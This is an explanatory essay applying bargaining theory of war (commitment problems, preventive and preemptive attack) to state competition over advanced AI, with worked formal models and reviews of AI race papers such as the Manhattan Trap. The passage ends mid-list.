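# Commitment problems and preventive attack in the race for advanced AI

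## Why a promise of future restraint may not be believed

In international relations, a commitment problem arises when two states would both prefer a peaceful bargain to a fight but cannot reach one, because both know that one of them will later have reason to break it. Shifts in power are a common source of the problem. A rising state, whose relative power both sides expect to grow, may promise to act with restraint later. If nothing will hold it to that promise once it is the stronger of the two, the declining state may do better to attack while it still has a fair chance of winning.

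Political scientists developed this argument to explain ordinary wars, most of them over territory and armies. AI policy researchers now apply it to states competing to build very capable AI. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, for instance, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure rivals who fear what it might do with such systems and who might use force to stop it from getting them. Nearly all of the logic in the AI version comes from the older theory, so this section explains that theory first.

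### The puzzle of war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) took as his central puzzle why wars recur even though they are costly. Whatever settlement a war ends in, both sides would have done better to agree to it beforehand and keep what they spent on fighting. Leaders who foresee the costs should therefore look for that settlement first, yet they sometimes fail to find it or agree on it. Fearon set aside wars that leaders start out of bias or folly, and wars that benefit leaders while soldiers and citizens suffer. He thought both kinds were important, but he wanted to know whether war could happen without them, between states that each act as a single, rational decision-maker.

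In a simple example, states A and B dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning the whole prize, and each loses 10 from the fighting, win or lose. Each can therefore expect 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 from war. Both would do better with any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 40. These divisions make up the bargaining range, in which A's share is between 40 and 60.

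Let *p* be A's chance of winning, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be the two sides' costs of war as fractions of the prize. A will accept no share smaller than *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub>, and B will let A have no more than *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The width of this range is *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, the total cost of fighting. A change in relative strength moves the range but does not close it. If A's chance of winning were 80 percent and each side's costs were 10 percent of the prize, the range for A's share would run from 70 to 90 percent. Because costs are measured relative to the prize, they also depend on how much each side values it. Two states with little to gain from beating each other have high costs in this sense even if neither expects much damage.

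Fearon needed three assumptions for this result and thought none of them demanding. First, there must be a true probability of victory, even if the two states estimate it differently. Second, leaders must not prefer an all-or-nothing gamble to a guaranteed share equal to the gamble's average payoff (he allowed that Hitler may have been an exception). Third, the states must be able to divide the prize, or to make up for an uneven division with money or concessions elsewhere.

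If Fearon is right, several familiar explanations of war are incomplete. No world government prevents states from attacking each other, and a state may expect to gain more from a war than it loses, but neither fact explains why two states would pass up a deal that was better for both. Fearon made the same objection to the usual account of preventive war, in which a declining power attacks because its rival is growing stronger. The rival does not want to be attacked while it is still weak, so it has reason to offer concessions, both now and in the future. An expected shift in power therefore cannot explain a war without an account of why those offers fail.

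### Three explanations, and the one that survives full information

Fearon found three answers that hold together logically: private information, indivisible stakes and commitment problems.

Private information is what each state knows about its own forces and resolve that the other does not. It can cause a war only if the two cannot credibly share it. Each has reason to bluff to get a better deal, or to hide its strengths to fight better, so neither can take the other's word. Just before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side's chances were fifty-fifty. Japan could not easily correct the Russian error, because Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its army, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have spoiled the plan. In the example of A and B, if both sides felt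 sure of victory, each would expect 90 from war, and no division of 100 gives both of them 90.

Indivisible stakes are prizes that cannot be split, such as a throne with two claimants. Fearon accepted that they could cause war in principle but doubted that they mattered much in practice, because states can usually pay compensation, take turns or draw lots. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, went further and argued that indivisibility is not a separate explanation for war. Fighting harms both sides whether or not the prize can be divided, so there is always some arrangement that both prefer to war. Two claimants could, for example, draw lots with the same odds of winning that a war would give them. But the loser of the draw might then fight anyway, because the parties cannot bind themselves to keep the bargain.

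This is a commitment problem, and it can arise without secrets or bluffing. In the example of A and B, suppose both know that they will divide the prize next year, and that by then A's chance of winning a war will have risen from 50 to 80 percent. B can expect 40 from attacking this year. If B waits, A will be able to expect 70 from a war next year and will accept no less, so B will get at most 30. If A bargains hard, B will get 10, which is all it could then expect from a war.

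A would like to promise B half of the prize. Both states want this promise to be credible, because half is more than the 40 that each would get if B attacked now. But next year A will be able to get at least 70, and nothing will stop it from demanding that much. B can foresee this, so it attacks now.

A may be sincere when it makes the promise, and B may know that it is. Neither state has misjudged anything, and neither likes war or wants conquest for its own sake. Fearon stressed this because older accounts of distrust between states had relied on doubts about the other side's motives, while in his account motives are known and never change. The distrust arises because the situation will give one party a reason to go back on its word.

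The example leaves out the possibility that A could make concessions to B in advance. In Fearon's own model, the two states bargain over the prize in every period, indefinitely, and the most A can offer is the whole prize in the first period, before the shift in power takes effect. This prevents war unless the shift is too large relative to the losses B would suffer in a war. A may also have reason to limit its own growth, or to hand over some of the sources of its new strength, to avoid being attacked. This is how Fearon interpreted the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain something too.

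In Fearon's account, a declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept after the rival has grown stronger" more than a later invasion. He illustrates this with the 1991 war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to have a great deal of leverage over the country. Levy's *Preventive War* includes a wider range of fears, among them the risk of having to fight later under worse conditions. The two views are compatible, because a state that expects to lose a later war will expect to make concessions without one, and the worse its prospects in that war, the more it will have to concede.

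Fearon's main historical example was Russia before 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and Austria-Hungary feared for its survival if a stronger Russia pressed its interests in the Balkans. Russian leaders might well have wanted to promise not to press so hard. But once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to accept a more aggressive Russian policy, so Russia would have been drawn into one whatever it had intended. Fearon thought such a promise too obviously unenforceable to be worth offering. He judged that fear of Russia's growth made German leaders much more willing to risk war. He did not claim that this commitment problem caused the First World War by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down over Serbia.

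### Preventive and preemptive attack

A preventive attack is force or sabotage that a state could put off but uses now because it expects a later conflict to go worse. Levy sums up this motive as "better now than later". A preemptive attack is one that a state makes because it believes the other side is about to strike whatever it does. Levy's own definition of preventive war is narrower. He counts only military force used against a shift in military power, and treats covert action as an alternative to it. The wider meaning is more useful for AI, because a state that wanted to slow a rival's AI programme might well try sabotage before bombing.

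Preemption can also come from a commitment problem. Fearon illustrated this with two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and neither can credibly promise not to. Suppose that a surprise attack raises a state's chance of winning a prize worth 100 from 50 to 65 percent and leaves its victim with a 35 percent chance. After subtracting its losses from the war, each side can expect 55 from striking first, and no division of the 100 gives both sides at least 55.

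Fearon doubted that states often face a case this extreme. European leaders in July 1914 apparently believed strongly in the advantage of striking first, yet they had been living at peace with the same weapons until that summer. He thought it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the bargaining range and so make other causes of war harder to manage. Powell later argued that preemptive and preventive attacks share one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power that no promise can offset.

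The two motives can also reinforce each other. A rising state that expects a preventive attack may consider striking first. Levy lists this among the questions historians have neglected, because most case studies cover only the state that attacked.

"Rational" here means that attacking is better for the attacker, by its own standards, than anything else it could do. A rational attack may still be unlawful, wrong or disastrous for everyone else. It may also be dangerous for the attacker, and Levy quotes Bismarck's remark that preventive war is "like suicide for fear of death".

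### Why advanced AI raises the question

Advanced AI is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Patell and Guest call it "powerful AI"; other writers call it artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence, which usually implies even better performance. Several American developers have said that they are trying to build it. If capable AI helps to build more capable AI, a state that got there a few months before its rivals could end up much further ahead. It might then use its systems to design new weapons, carry out devastating cyber-attacks or run influence campaigns abroad. Some writers believe that it could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to secure its preferred outcomes against all other states and to keep that position. It is very doubtful that AI could give any state so much power over a nuclear-armed rival, but as Patell and Guest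 point out, rivals may act on the fear of it even if it is technically impossible.

For the declining state this would be the problem of A and B in its worst form. No court can hold a great power to its promises today either, but other states can punish it for breaking them by withholding trade, rearming or refusing the next agreement. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would have little to fear from such punishment. Like the gunslinger who has already been shot, its rivals could not rely on the prospect of future dealings to protect them. They would most fear what Patell and Guest call "trampling", in which the leader uses its advantage to undermine another country's survival. A government that thought this likely might accept some risk of nuclear war to avoid it.

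A leader in AI would need time to turn a clear lead into an unassailable one. During this consolidation phase, rivals can still do the leader serious harm, so it badly needs them to believe its promises at the time when they have the most reason to question whether it will keep them afterwards. It is unclear whether a short phase would be more dangerous than a long one. A short phase gives a rival less time to prepare an attack, but also less time to build up its own strength, find allies or reach an accommodation. Levy expects a rapid shift in power to make a military response more likely because it leaves less time for these alternatives. The rival may also doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the leader is on course to get one, or that the leader would use it to harm others. Patell and Guest argue that under such doubts a promise of restraint may only have to make the rival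 confident enough to hold back, even if it is not fully convincing.

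## Formal models: when a power shift makes war rational

The example of A and B showed that a shift in power can make a promise worthless. Political scientists use formal models to study how large or how fast the shift must be before attacking is worthwhile, and how destructive war must be to rule an attack out. They set out the two states' choices and payoffs as a game, then calculate what each state would do. The approach is well established. Lake and Wan (2025) note in *Paradigm Shift* that the view of war as failed bargaining has displaced the older view of war as a pursuit of victory in the field's widely used textbooks.

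These models show what two states would do if they expected a large shift in power, but not whether AI will produce one. Their results depend on their assumptions, and much of the later research consists of changing an assumption and checking whether war still follows.

### Deriving the condition for war

Two states share a prize that yields 1 unit of benefit every period, forever. Both value a benefit next period at a fraction *D* of the same benefit now. This fraction is the discount factor, and the closer it is to 1, the more patient the states are. The whole prize is worth 1 + *D* + *D*² + … = 1/(1 − *D*).

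In each period the rising state offers a division of that period's benefit, and the declining state either accepts it or goes to war. A war ends the game and permanently destroys a share *d* of the prize, and the winner keeps the rest forever. The declining state would win with probability *p* if it fought now, and with a lower probability *p*′ if it fought in any later period. Neither state has any secrets from the other.

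Next period, when the shift is over, a war would be worth *p*′(1 − *d*)/(1 − *D*) to the declining state, which is its chance of winning multiplied by what the war would leave of the prize. The rising state has to offer that much to avoid a fight and has no reason to offer more, so the declining state can count on exactly this amount from next period onwards.

In the present period, the rising state can hand over at most the whole current benefit, which is 1. It would like to add a generous share of later benefits, but the declining state knows that it will not pay them. The best peace that the declining state can get is therefore

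1 + *D* × *p*′(1 − *d*)/(1 − *D*),

while a war now is worth

*p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *D*).

The declining state attacks if the second amount is larger than the first. Multiplying both by (1 − *D*)/(1 − *d*) and rearranging gives the condition for war:

*p* − *D* × *p*′ > (1 − *D*)/(1 − *d*).

The left side increases with the declining state's loss of power, and the right side increases with the destructiveness of war, so provoking a more destructive war requires a larger loss of power. If the condition does not hold, the rising state can prevent war by making an acceptable offer. It will want to do so because it keeps whatever the war would have destroyed.

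### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates for a real AI race. Let *D* be 0.9, so that the whole prize is worth 10, and let the declining state's chance of winning fall from 0.5 to 0.1 at once. If war destroys a fifth of the prize (*d* = 0.2), attacking now is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4.00 to the declining state, while the best peace is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 10 = 1.72. It therefore attacks, even though war leaves the two states with a total of 8 instead of the 10 they could have shared in peace, which is the waste that puzzled Fearon.

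War remains the better choice for the declining state until *d* passes about 0.76. The threshold is this high because destruction lowers the value of waiting as well as the value of fighting. The more a war would destroy, the weaker the declining state's threat to start one next period, and the less it can demand then.

| Case | Attacking now | Best peace | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden fall, *d* = 0.2 | 4.00 | 1.72 | Attack |
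| Sudden fall, *d* = 0.7 | 1.50 | 1.27 | Attack |
| Sudden fall, *d* = 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.18 | Peace |
| Same fall in ten equal steps, *d* = 0.2 | 4.00 | 4.31 | Peace |

The last row shows the effect of a slower shift, in which the declining state's chance of winning falls by 4 points each period. It will still have a 0.46 chance next period, so the rising state will still have to offer it good terms then. To prevent war this period, the rising state needs to hand over only about 0.69 of the current benefit. It can offer a little less in each later period, down to 0.08 once the shift is complete. The declining state ends up just as weak as after the sudden fall, yet it receives benefits worth 4.00 in all, because it gets most of the concessions while it can still fight for them. At *d* = 0.2, war becomes rational when the first step is a little over 8 points, so the same total fall would lead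 to war if it took four equal steps but not if it took five.

If a period is a year, a lead in AI that took a decade to become decisive would be much easier to bargain over than one that took a few months, even if the final balance of power were the same. This gives some support to the view that a short consolidation phase is more dangerous than a long one, at least if the declining state has time to attack.

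So far both states have been certain that the shift will happen. Suppose instead that the declining state's chance of winning will drop to 0.1 with some probability and will otherwise stay at 0.5. Attacking is then rational if that probability exceeds about 0.21 when *d* = 0.2, or about 0.79 when *d* = 0.7. A state that expects war to do little damage may thus attack even if it thinks the shift probably won't happen. However, the calculation assumes that the state must decide before it learns whether the shift will happen. If it could wait for better evidence and still attack in time, it would have good reason to wait.

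### Powell's general condition

Powell derived a condition for war that applies well beyond this game. He considered any two parties who divide a stream of benefits and cannot bind themselves to future divisions. Each can use force to secure some minimum for itself, but doing so destroys part of the stream. The use of force might be a war between states, a coup or a civil war.

Let *B* be the value of the whole prize, and let *M* be what a party could secure by force. The most that the rising party can credibly promise for the future is everything except its own *M*, since it will never settle for less than it could take. Powell showed that if this promise, together with the whole of the current benefit, is worth less than the declining party's *M*, the parties fight. He rearranged this as

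*D* × *M*<sub>rising</sub>(next) − *M*<sub>rising</sub>(now) > *B* − [*M*<sub>rising</sub>(now) + *M*<sub>declining</sub>(now)].

The left side is the growth in the rising party's power from one period to the next. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what the two parties would save by not fighting. Bargaining fails when this growth exceeds the surplus. In the worked example at *d* = 0.2, the growth is 2.48 and the surplus is 2, so the states fight.

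Written in the terms of the earlier derivation, Powell's condition becomes

*p* − *D* × *p*′ > 1/(1 − *d*) − *D*.

The right side is larger than before by *D* × *d*/(1 − *d*), so this condition is harder to meet. In the first game, the rising state makes the offers and keeps everything saved by avoiding a later war. Powell's condition allows the declining state to receive that saving instead, and in his treatment of preventive war the declining state makes the offers. In the worked example, giving the saving to the declining state raises the value of the best peace from 1.72 to 3.52. War is still better at *d* = 0.2, where it is worth 4.00, but it stops being better when *d* passes about 0.24, instead of 0.76.

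For any level of destruction between those two figures, whether war occurs depends on which state will have the stronger bargaining position in later negotiations. A declining state that kept a strong bargaining position, perhaps through a right to propose terms, might have no need to attack even if the military balance shifted just as far against it. But a rising state might ignore such a right as easily as any other promise.

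The contrast is sharpest when both states are very patient. As *D* approaches 1, Powell's condition requires the declining state's chance of winning to fall by more than *d*/(1 − *d*), which is 25 percentage points at *d* = 0.2. If the rising state makes the offers, any sudden fall is enough, however destructive the war, because one period's benefit is too small a part of the prize to compensate for a permanent loss of power.

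The figure *d*/(1 − *d*) comes up in two other settings that Powell examined. In a crisis where each side would do better by striking first, a state that talks gives its opponent the chance to strike, which shifts power towards the opponent. For patient states, bargaining fails if the difference between attacking first and being attacked first is greater than *d*/(1 − *d*). The earlier example of a surprise attack meets this condition, because the difference was 30 points and war destroyed a fifth of the prize, which puts the threshold at 25 points.

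The other setting is bargaining over something that is itself a source of strength, such as a strategic mountain pass. Each concession strengthens the side that receives it and so may invite further demands. But in a model that Fearon published in 1996, the states never fight as long as small concessions lead only to small changes in power. They fight if some concession makes power jump. Powell found that if war destroys a share *d* of the prize instead of causing a fixed loss, the jump must be at least *d*/(1 − *d*) to ensure war, and he doubted that natural barriers often shift power that much.

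Powell also identified two reasons states might attack even without a shift in power between them. One is the cost of deterrence. A state that must spend heavily on arms in every period to deter a rival may prefer to fight once and, if it wins, stop spending. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Powell notes that Eisenhower seems to have believed deterrence would work, so his worry was its cost.

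The second reason is domestic politics. If winning a war would improve a government's chances of staying in office, the government may prefer a large share of a smaller prize to a small share of a larger one. Its domestic opponents might like to buy it off, but they cannot commit to treating it well once they hold power. A state could then go to war even though settling would be better for the state as a whole.

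### What nuclear retaliation changes

None of these calculations includes nuclear weapons. If any attack brings nuclear retaliation that lowers the declining state's payoff by a further 5, an attack at *d* = 0.2 is worth 4 − 5 = −1. Peace is never worth less than 0 in this model, because the rising state can at worst offer nothing, so the declining state does not attack, however far and fast its power is falling.

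The declining state, however, is in a very weak bargaining position. It can no longer credibly threaten war, so the rising state need not offer it anything. Retaliation may also be uncertain. If the declining state puts the chance of retaliation at 60 percent, the expected loss is 3 and an attack is worth 1.00, equal to the most the rising state can offer to prevent it. Below 60 percent, an attack is again worth more than any offer the rising state can make.

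The argument from retaliation also assumes that peace cannot be worse than getting none of the prize. The "trampling" that Patell and Guest describe would be worse. Suppose the declining state is certain that its rival will subjugate it next period, and considers this as bad as nuclear retaliation, a loss of 5. Even if it receives the whole benefit this period, waiting is worth only 1 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5. Attacking, which is worth −1, is now the better choice, although the retaliation has not changed.

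An attack is rational for a state that fears subjugation only if attacking reduces that danger enough to justify the nuclear losses. If losing the war would also lead to subjugation, the declining state has an even chance of suffering both losses, and an attack is worth 4 − 5 − 2.5 = −3.5, the same as waiting. Whether AI could ever allow one nuclear power to subjugate another is a technical question that these models leave open.

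### Bargaining over the shift itself

In the models discussed so far, states cannot control the shift in power and can bargain only over the benefits. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, formalized Fearon's suggestion that a rising state might limit its own strength to avoid an attack. A state that scraps a warship today will not have it next year, even if its intentions change.

Chadefaux starts with the ordinary commitment problem in a two-period game, where war breaks out only if the rising state's chance of winning more than doubles. The sudden shift in the worked example, from 0.5 to 0.9, would therefore not cause war in this game. With only two periods, the benefit that the rising state can concede in the first is more than half of the total to be divided. The worked example led to war largely because the winner could expect to enjoy its victory forever.

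He then lets each offer also divide the resources that determine who would win a war. Every equilibrium of this game (every pair of strategies that neither state could improve on at any stage by changing its own) is peaceful, no matter how large or fast the shift would otherwise have been. In the worked example, the rising state would only need to limit its first-period gain to about 8 points instead of 40. It could keep growing at that pace and eventually become just as strong. It would also be better off, since it can expect 6 from a peaceful, gradual rise and only 4 if its rival attacks.

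States have made bargains of this kind. In the eighteenth century Choiseul, the French foreign minister, kept his country's navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. After the First World War, the United States had the money to overtake the Royal Navy and had announced it would build a fleet "second to none". The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of five powers and involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In 1951 France and West Germany placed their coal and steel industries under a common authority, partly so that each would have early warning if the other began to rearm.

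It is hard to know whether any of these agreements prevented a war, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Chadefaux thinks the visible cases understate how common the practice is, since a state may quietly decide not to build a weapon if it expects its rivals to object. That is plausible but hard to test, because a long peace between two states could mean that one of them held back or that neither ever thought of attacking.

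Chadefaux identifies several ways such bargaining can fail, and some look relevant to AI. One is that a state cannot easily give up knowledge, training or experience. Chadefaux considers this less serious than it sounds, because these strengths are usually of no use without material ones, which a state can give up to reduce its power. By that reasoning, a state that could not unlearn how to train an AI system could still limit the number of chips it had for training. This would work less well if better methods kept reducing the number of chips required.

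Some capabilities are also indivisible. Chadefaux gives the example of a state's first nuclear weapon, which greatly increases its power in a single step. The rising state may have no concession of the right size to offer, because a small one will not satisfy its rival and a large one will expose the rising state to the same danger from that rival. If a decisive strategic advantage in AI came at some threshold rather than gradually, negotiators would face a severe form of this problem.

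Finally, the things that make a state strong may be the same things that make it rich. Chadefaux observes that China might not be willing to slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. When he assumes that benefits and power overlap completely, war becomes possible again if the two states value the future differently. A patient rising state will make large sacrifices now because it expects to recover them later, but an impatient one will not, and a declining rival that cares a lot about the future may then fight. He suggests that a declining autocracy facing a rising democracy might be the most dangerous pair, because autocratic leaders can be more patient. But he admits that nobody can observe discount rates directly, so this is only a conjecture. With advanced AI, benefits and power would probably overlap a good deal, since the systems that could strengthen an army could also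 raise incomes and speed up medical research.

### Deterring the rise

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, also question the same assumption. They argue that most large, rapid shifts in power result from military investments that a state chooses to make. If a rival can see the investment and would attack in response, the state has good reason not to make it. In their model, peace prevails when investment is perfectly transparent, because the threat of preventive war deters the investment.

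The worked example can illustrate this if the rising state can choose whether to go from 0.5 to 0.9. If it stays as it is, it can expect 6. If it arms openly and its rival attacks, it can expect 4, so it will not arm openly. If it arms in secret and its rival finds out too late to stop it, it can expect 8.88 before paying for the weapons. The rival knows about this temptation. At *d* = 0.2, it would attack if it saw about a 21 percent chance that the other state was secretly arming, even if that state offered it the whole of the current benefit. Debs and Monteiro likewise conclude that a state may strike without conclusive evidence that its rival is arming. A state that is not arming can then be attacked because it cannot prove that it is not.

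For AI, this makes inspection look more valuable than it would if the shift were inevitable. But the threat deters a rise only if the declining state would carry it out, and in the worked example it would not when *d* is above 0.76 or nuclear retaliation is certain. A country's firms may also build advanced AI for profit, whatever its army wants. The country would then lose much more by giving up AI than by forgoing a weapon, and AI would resemble the economic growth in older models more than the military investments in this one.

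More information can also make war more likely. Powell's example is Britain in 1939, which became surer of Hitler's aims after he occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, and also surer that it could not accept them. The usual models of war from private information predict instead that Britain would have been ready to satisfy Hitler once it knew what he wanted. The two arguments are compatible, because transparency helps when a state can still choose not to become a threat and wants to show that it has made that choice. It will not reassure anyone if the state is plainly becoming a threat anyway.

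### Alternatives to full-scale war

In the basic model, the declining state can only accept an offer or start a decisive war, but real governments have options in between. Schram (2021) analysed one he called "hassling", in which a declining power starts low-level conflicts to slow its rival's rise. Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, report his result that this can solve the commitment problem. Hassling is wasteful, but slowing the shift in power gives the declining state less reason to go to war.

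In the worked example, suppose that hassling uses up a fifth of the current benefit but permanently limits the fall in the declining state's chance of winning to 5 percentage points. The rising state can now offer at most 0.8 this period, but the declining state can count on another 3.24 later. The total, 4.04, is just enough to make peace better than war, which is worth 4.00. If hassling only postponed the fall by a period, the declining state would face the same choice next period and would have to keep hassling to avoid war.

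Sabotaging an AI programme would be a natural form of hassling, and it also counts as a preventive attack under the definition used here. Schram's result is reassuring about the danger of all-out war, but it gives no reason to expect a declining state to leave its rival's data centres alone. It may even suggest that the state would attack them, since a government that would never start a war might consider sabotage if it were cheap and effective enough. The conflict might not then stay at a low level, particularly if the rising state retaliated.

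In Liu and Wen's own model, the rising state can make war less attractive by waiting to remove a trade barrier that reduces the value of the market the two states are competing over. By "war" they mean mainly a trade war, although they allow for a military reading. The barrier leaves the declining state with less to win by fighting now. War would also make the barrier permanent, ending the hope of a larger market later. The barrier does not slow the shift in power, and after the shift the rising state removes it and keeps most of the gain.

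Their model uses fixed war costs instead of a destroyed share, but the worked example carries over if an attack costs the declining state 1. Without a barrier, an attack is again worth 4.00 and the best peace 1.00. A barrier that held the market to a quarter of its potential would be just enough to prevent war, because it would reduce both values to 0.25. The rising state would give up three-quarters of the first period's benefit but would still be far better off than if its rival attacked.

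Liu and Wen use the model to explain trade relations between the United States and China. In their account, high barriers made a trade war unattractive to the United States in the decades before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Once the barriers came down, there was more to fight over, and the United States started a trade war in 2018. The timing fits, but they also say that the shift in power grew after 2001 and that conflict became less costly for the United States. Either of these two changes would have made a trade war more likely in any model of this family, so the case cannot show how much lowering the barriers contributed.

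The mechanism also depends on what the attacker wants. A state that hopes to capture a market will hesitate if the market is small, but the amount it could seize would matter much less if it only wanted to stop a rival from completing an advanced AI system.

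## Models and arguments written for AI races

Fearon, Powell and their successors mostly had armies, territory and trade in mind. Models and arguments written for AI fall into two families: race models, in which states choose how fast to build AI, and attack models, in which they choose whether to use force against a state that is building it. Race models can explain why both sides hurry and accept risks they would rather avoid, but they cannot be used to test whether preventive attack is rational because they don't include the option to attack.

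The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* similarly separates building nuclear weapons from using them. Suppose building them lowers a state's payoff by 1, and a state that builds alone can take 2 from its rival. Building then yields 1 instead of 0 if the rival does not build, and −1 instead of −2 if it does. Each state therefore builds, although both would prefer that neither did, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Using the weapons is a different game, because when each side can destroy the other, neither wants to strike as long as it expects the other to hold back.

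The word "preemption" can obscure this difference because it does not always refer to an attack. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, uses it to mean launching an unfinished and unsafe AGI system before a rival can launch its own.

### Choosing how fast to build

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, an American policy research organisation, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) present a simple model of a race between two countries. The countries choose at the same time between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one, which puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them will build AGI. The country that builds it receives a payoff *A*, and the other receives *B* from adopting it. If both choose the same strategy, they have equal chances of building it. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance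 falls to *x*, less than one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which accounts for misuse of the technology, loss of control over it and conflict between great powers.

A country whose rival stays at the baseline gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) by accelerating, but it also incurs *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the gain is smaller, they are in a coordination game, in which each prefers the baseline as long as it expects the other to choose it too. In both games, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should do the same, since it will incur *c* either way.

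To illustrate, let *A* be 10, *B* be 2 and *x* be 0.25, so that the gain from accelerating is 2.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Own payoff, *c* = 1 | Own payoff, *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 7 | 5 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 3 | 1 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 5 | 3 |

When *c* is 3, a country should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is greater than two in three. That threshold is the gain divided by *c*, so it falls to one in five when *c* is 10. A greater shared danger makes cooperation possible with less trust, provided both governments believe in the danger.

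Abraham and colleagues also model a race over many rounds, with a fixed chance that AGI arrives in each. Until it does, the countries collect smaller benefits from ordinary progress. In the version where each country commits to one speed for the whole race, cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma requires that a country get more of these interim benefits when both stay at the baseline than when it accelerates alone. With *c* at 1 and a 10 percent chance of AGI per round, the difference must exceed about 0.11 a round. With a 50 percent chance it must exceed 1, so restraint is harder to sustain when AGI seems close.

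If countries can change speed during the race, each can threaten to accelerate permanently once the other does. This may deter cheating, but only if they can detect it and the race is still on. A country that has already won has no reason to fear the threat, and the same problem undermines promises of later restraint.

The model does not include attack as an option. War between great powers is one of the costs in *c*, so it happens as a side effect of acceleration rather than by a government's choice. The model also assumes that *B* is positive, so coming second is disappointing but never disastrous, whereas preventive attack makes most sense for a state that expects a disaster.

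To add the missing move, suppose that a country still at the baseline could sabotage an accelerating rival and restore equal chances, at a cost of *k*. In the example with *c* = 1, its payoff would rise from 3 to 5 − *k*, so sabotage would be worthwhile if *k* were less than 2. This limit is the same (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) that gave the rival a reason to accelerate, so the more a state can gain by pulling ahead, the greater the cost its rival should accept to stop it. But a country that could accelerate too would get the same benefit without incurring *k*, so sabotage would appeal mainly to one with no other way of catching up.

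### Sabotage and shared risks

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) comes closer to an attack model. It starts with the United States and China in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Economic growth is highest if both cooperate, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other.

That result comes from a game with one round, so the players have no later conflict to fear. They sabotage each other because they benefit immediately, not because either expects to decline, so the result is not yet evidence for preventive attack. Root's later versions are more relevant. He adds "wonder weapons" that might follow from breakthroughs in AGI, repeated rounds and the possibility of a preemptive strike, and finds that each of these increases competition and instability.

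The finding about repeated rounds seems to conflict with the RAND race model, where repetition can support restraint. Both could be right. Repetition helps when a state that suffers in one round can punish the other in the next. It may do harm if a win in one round strengthens the winner in all later rounds, because a state then has to avoid losing even once.

In his last version, Root includes dangers that build up and threaten both countries, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems and misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend). He concludes that these dangers could create conditions for the two countries to cooperate on nonproliferation.

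A shared danger can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium. Suppose, for illustration, that cooperation is worth 3 to each country and mutual sabotage 2, while a country that sabotages alone gets 4 and its victim gets 1. Each country then does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does. If any sabotage also creates a danger that lowers both countries' payoffs by 2, sabotaging alone is worth only 2, so a country that expects the other to cooperate does better by cooperating too. Mutual sabotage is still an equilibrium, so the countries may not cooperate.

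This works only if the danger is greater when the countries are in conflict. A danger that was the same either way would lower all four payoffs equally and leave the countries' incentives unchanged. Shared risks could even strengthen the case for sabotage, since a government that thought its rival was about to lose control of an AI system would have a reason to disable the system apart from the balance of power.

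### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on relations with China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI before anyone else. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the case for such a race is self-defeating. They grant two premises that they think its supporters need: that superintelligence would give the state that built it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, understand what superintelligence would mean and put their own survival first. They argue that if both are true, China or Russia would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack data centres and chip factories to stop it. They call such an attack preemptive, but it would be preventive in the sense used here.

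Katzke and Futerman assume the first premise for the sake of argument. They say that it requires a sudden leap in military capability, because rivals could match or obstruct gradual gains, and that the leap must also overcome nuclear deterrence. But a rival can attack in time only if it sees the leap coming. A leap can be both sudden and expected, because a government might watch a project grow for years without knowing which month would be decisive. The government would then have to attack on a guess or wait for better evidence.

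The second premise also gives the rival a reason not to attack, because a state that puts survival first will be very reluctant to start a war with a nuclear power. Katzke and Futerman accept that full nuclear retaliation would be about as bad for the attacker as letting the American project succeed. Their argument therefore depends on a limited attack, perhaps with cyber operations or conventional weapons, and on the attacker's belief that the conflict would stay limited.

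If subjugation by a rival with advanced AI and retaliation for an attack would be equally bad, an attack is worthwhile only when it lowers the risk of subjugation by more than it raises the risk of retaliation. A state that could cut its chance of subjugation from 50 to 20 percent should accept up to a 30 percent risk of retaliation. A cyber-attack that delayed the rival's project by a few months would probably reduce the danger much less, and so justify much less risk. The attacker needs an operation large enough to remove the rival's lead but small enough not to provoke a nuclear response, and it is not obvious that one exists.

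Katzke and Futerman see three ways in which the United States might race without a serious risk of war, and reject all of them:

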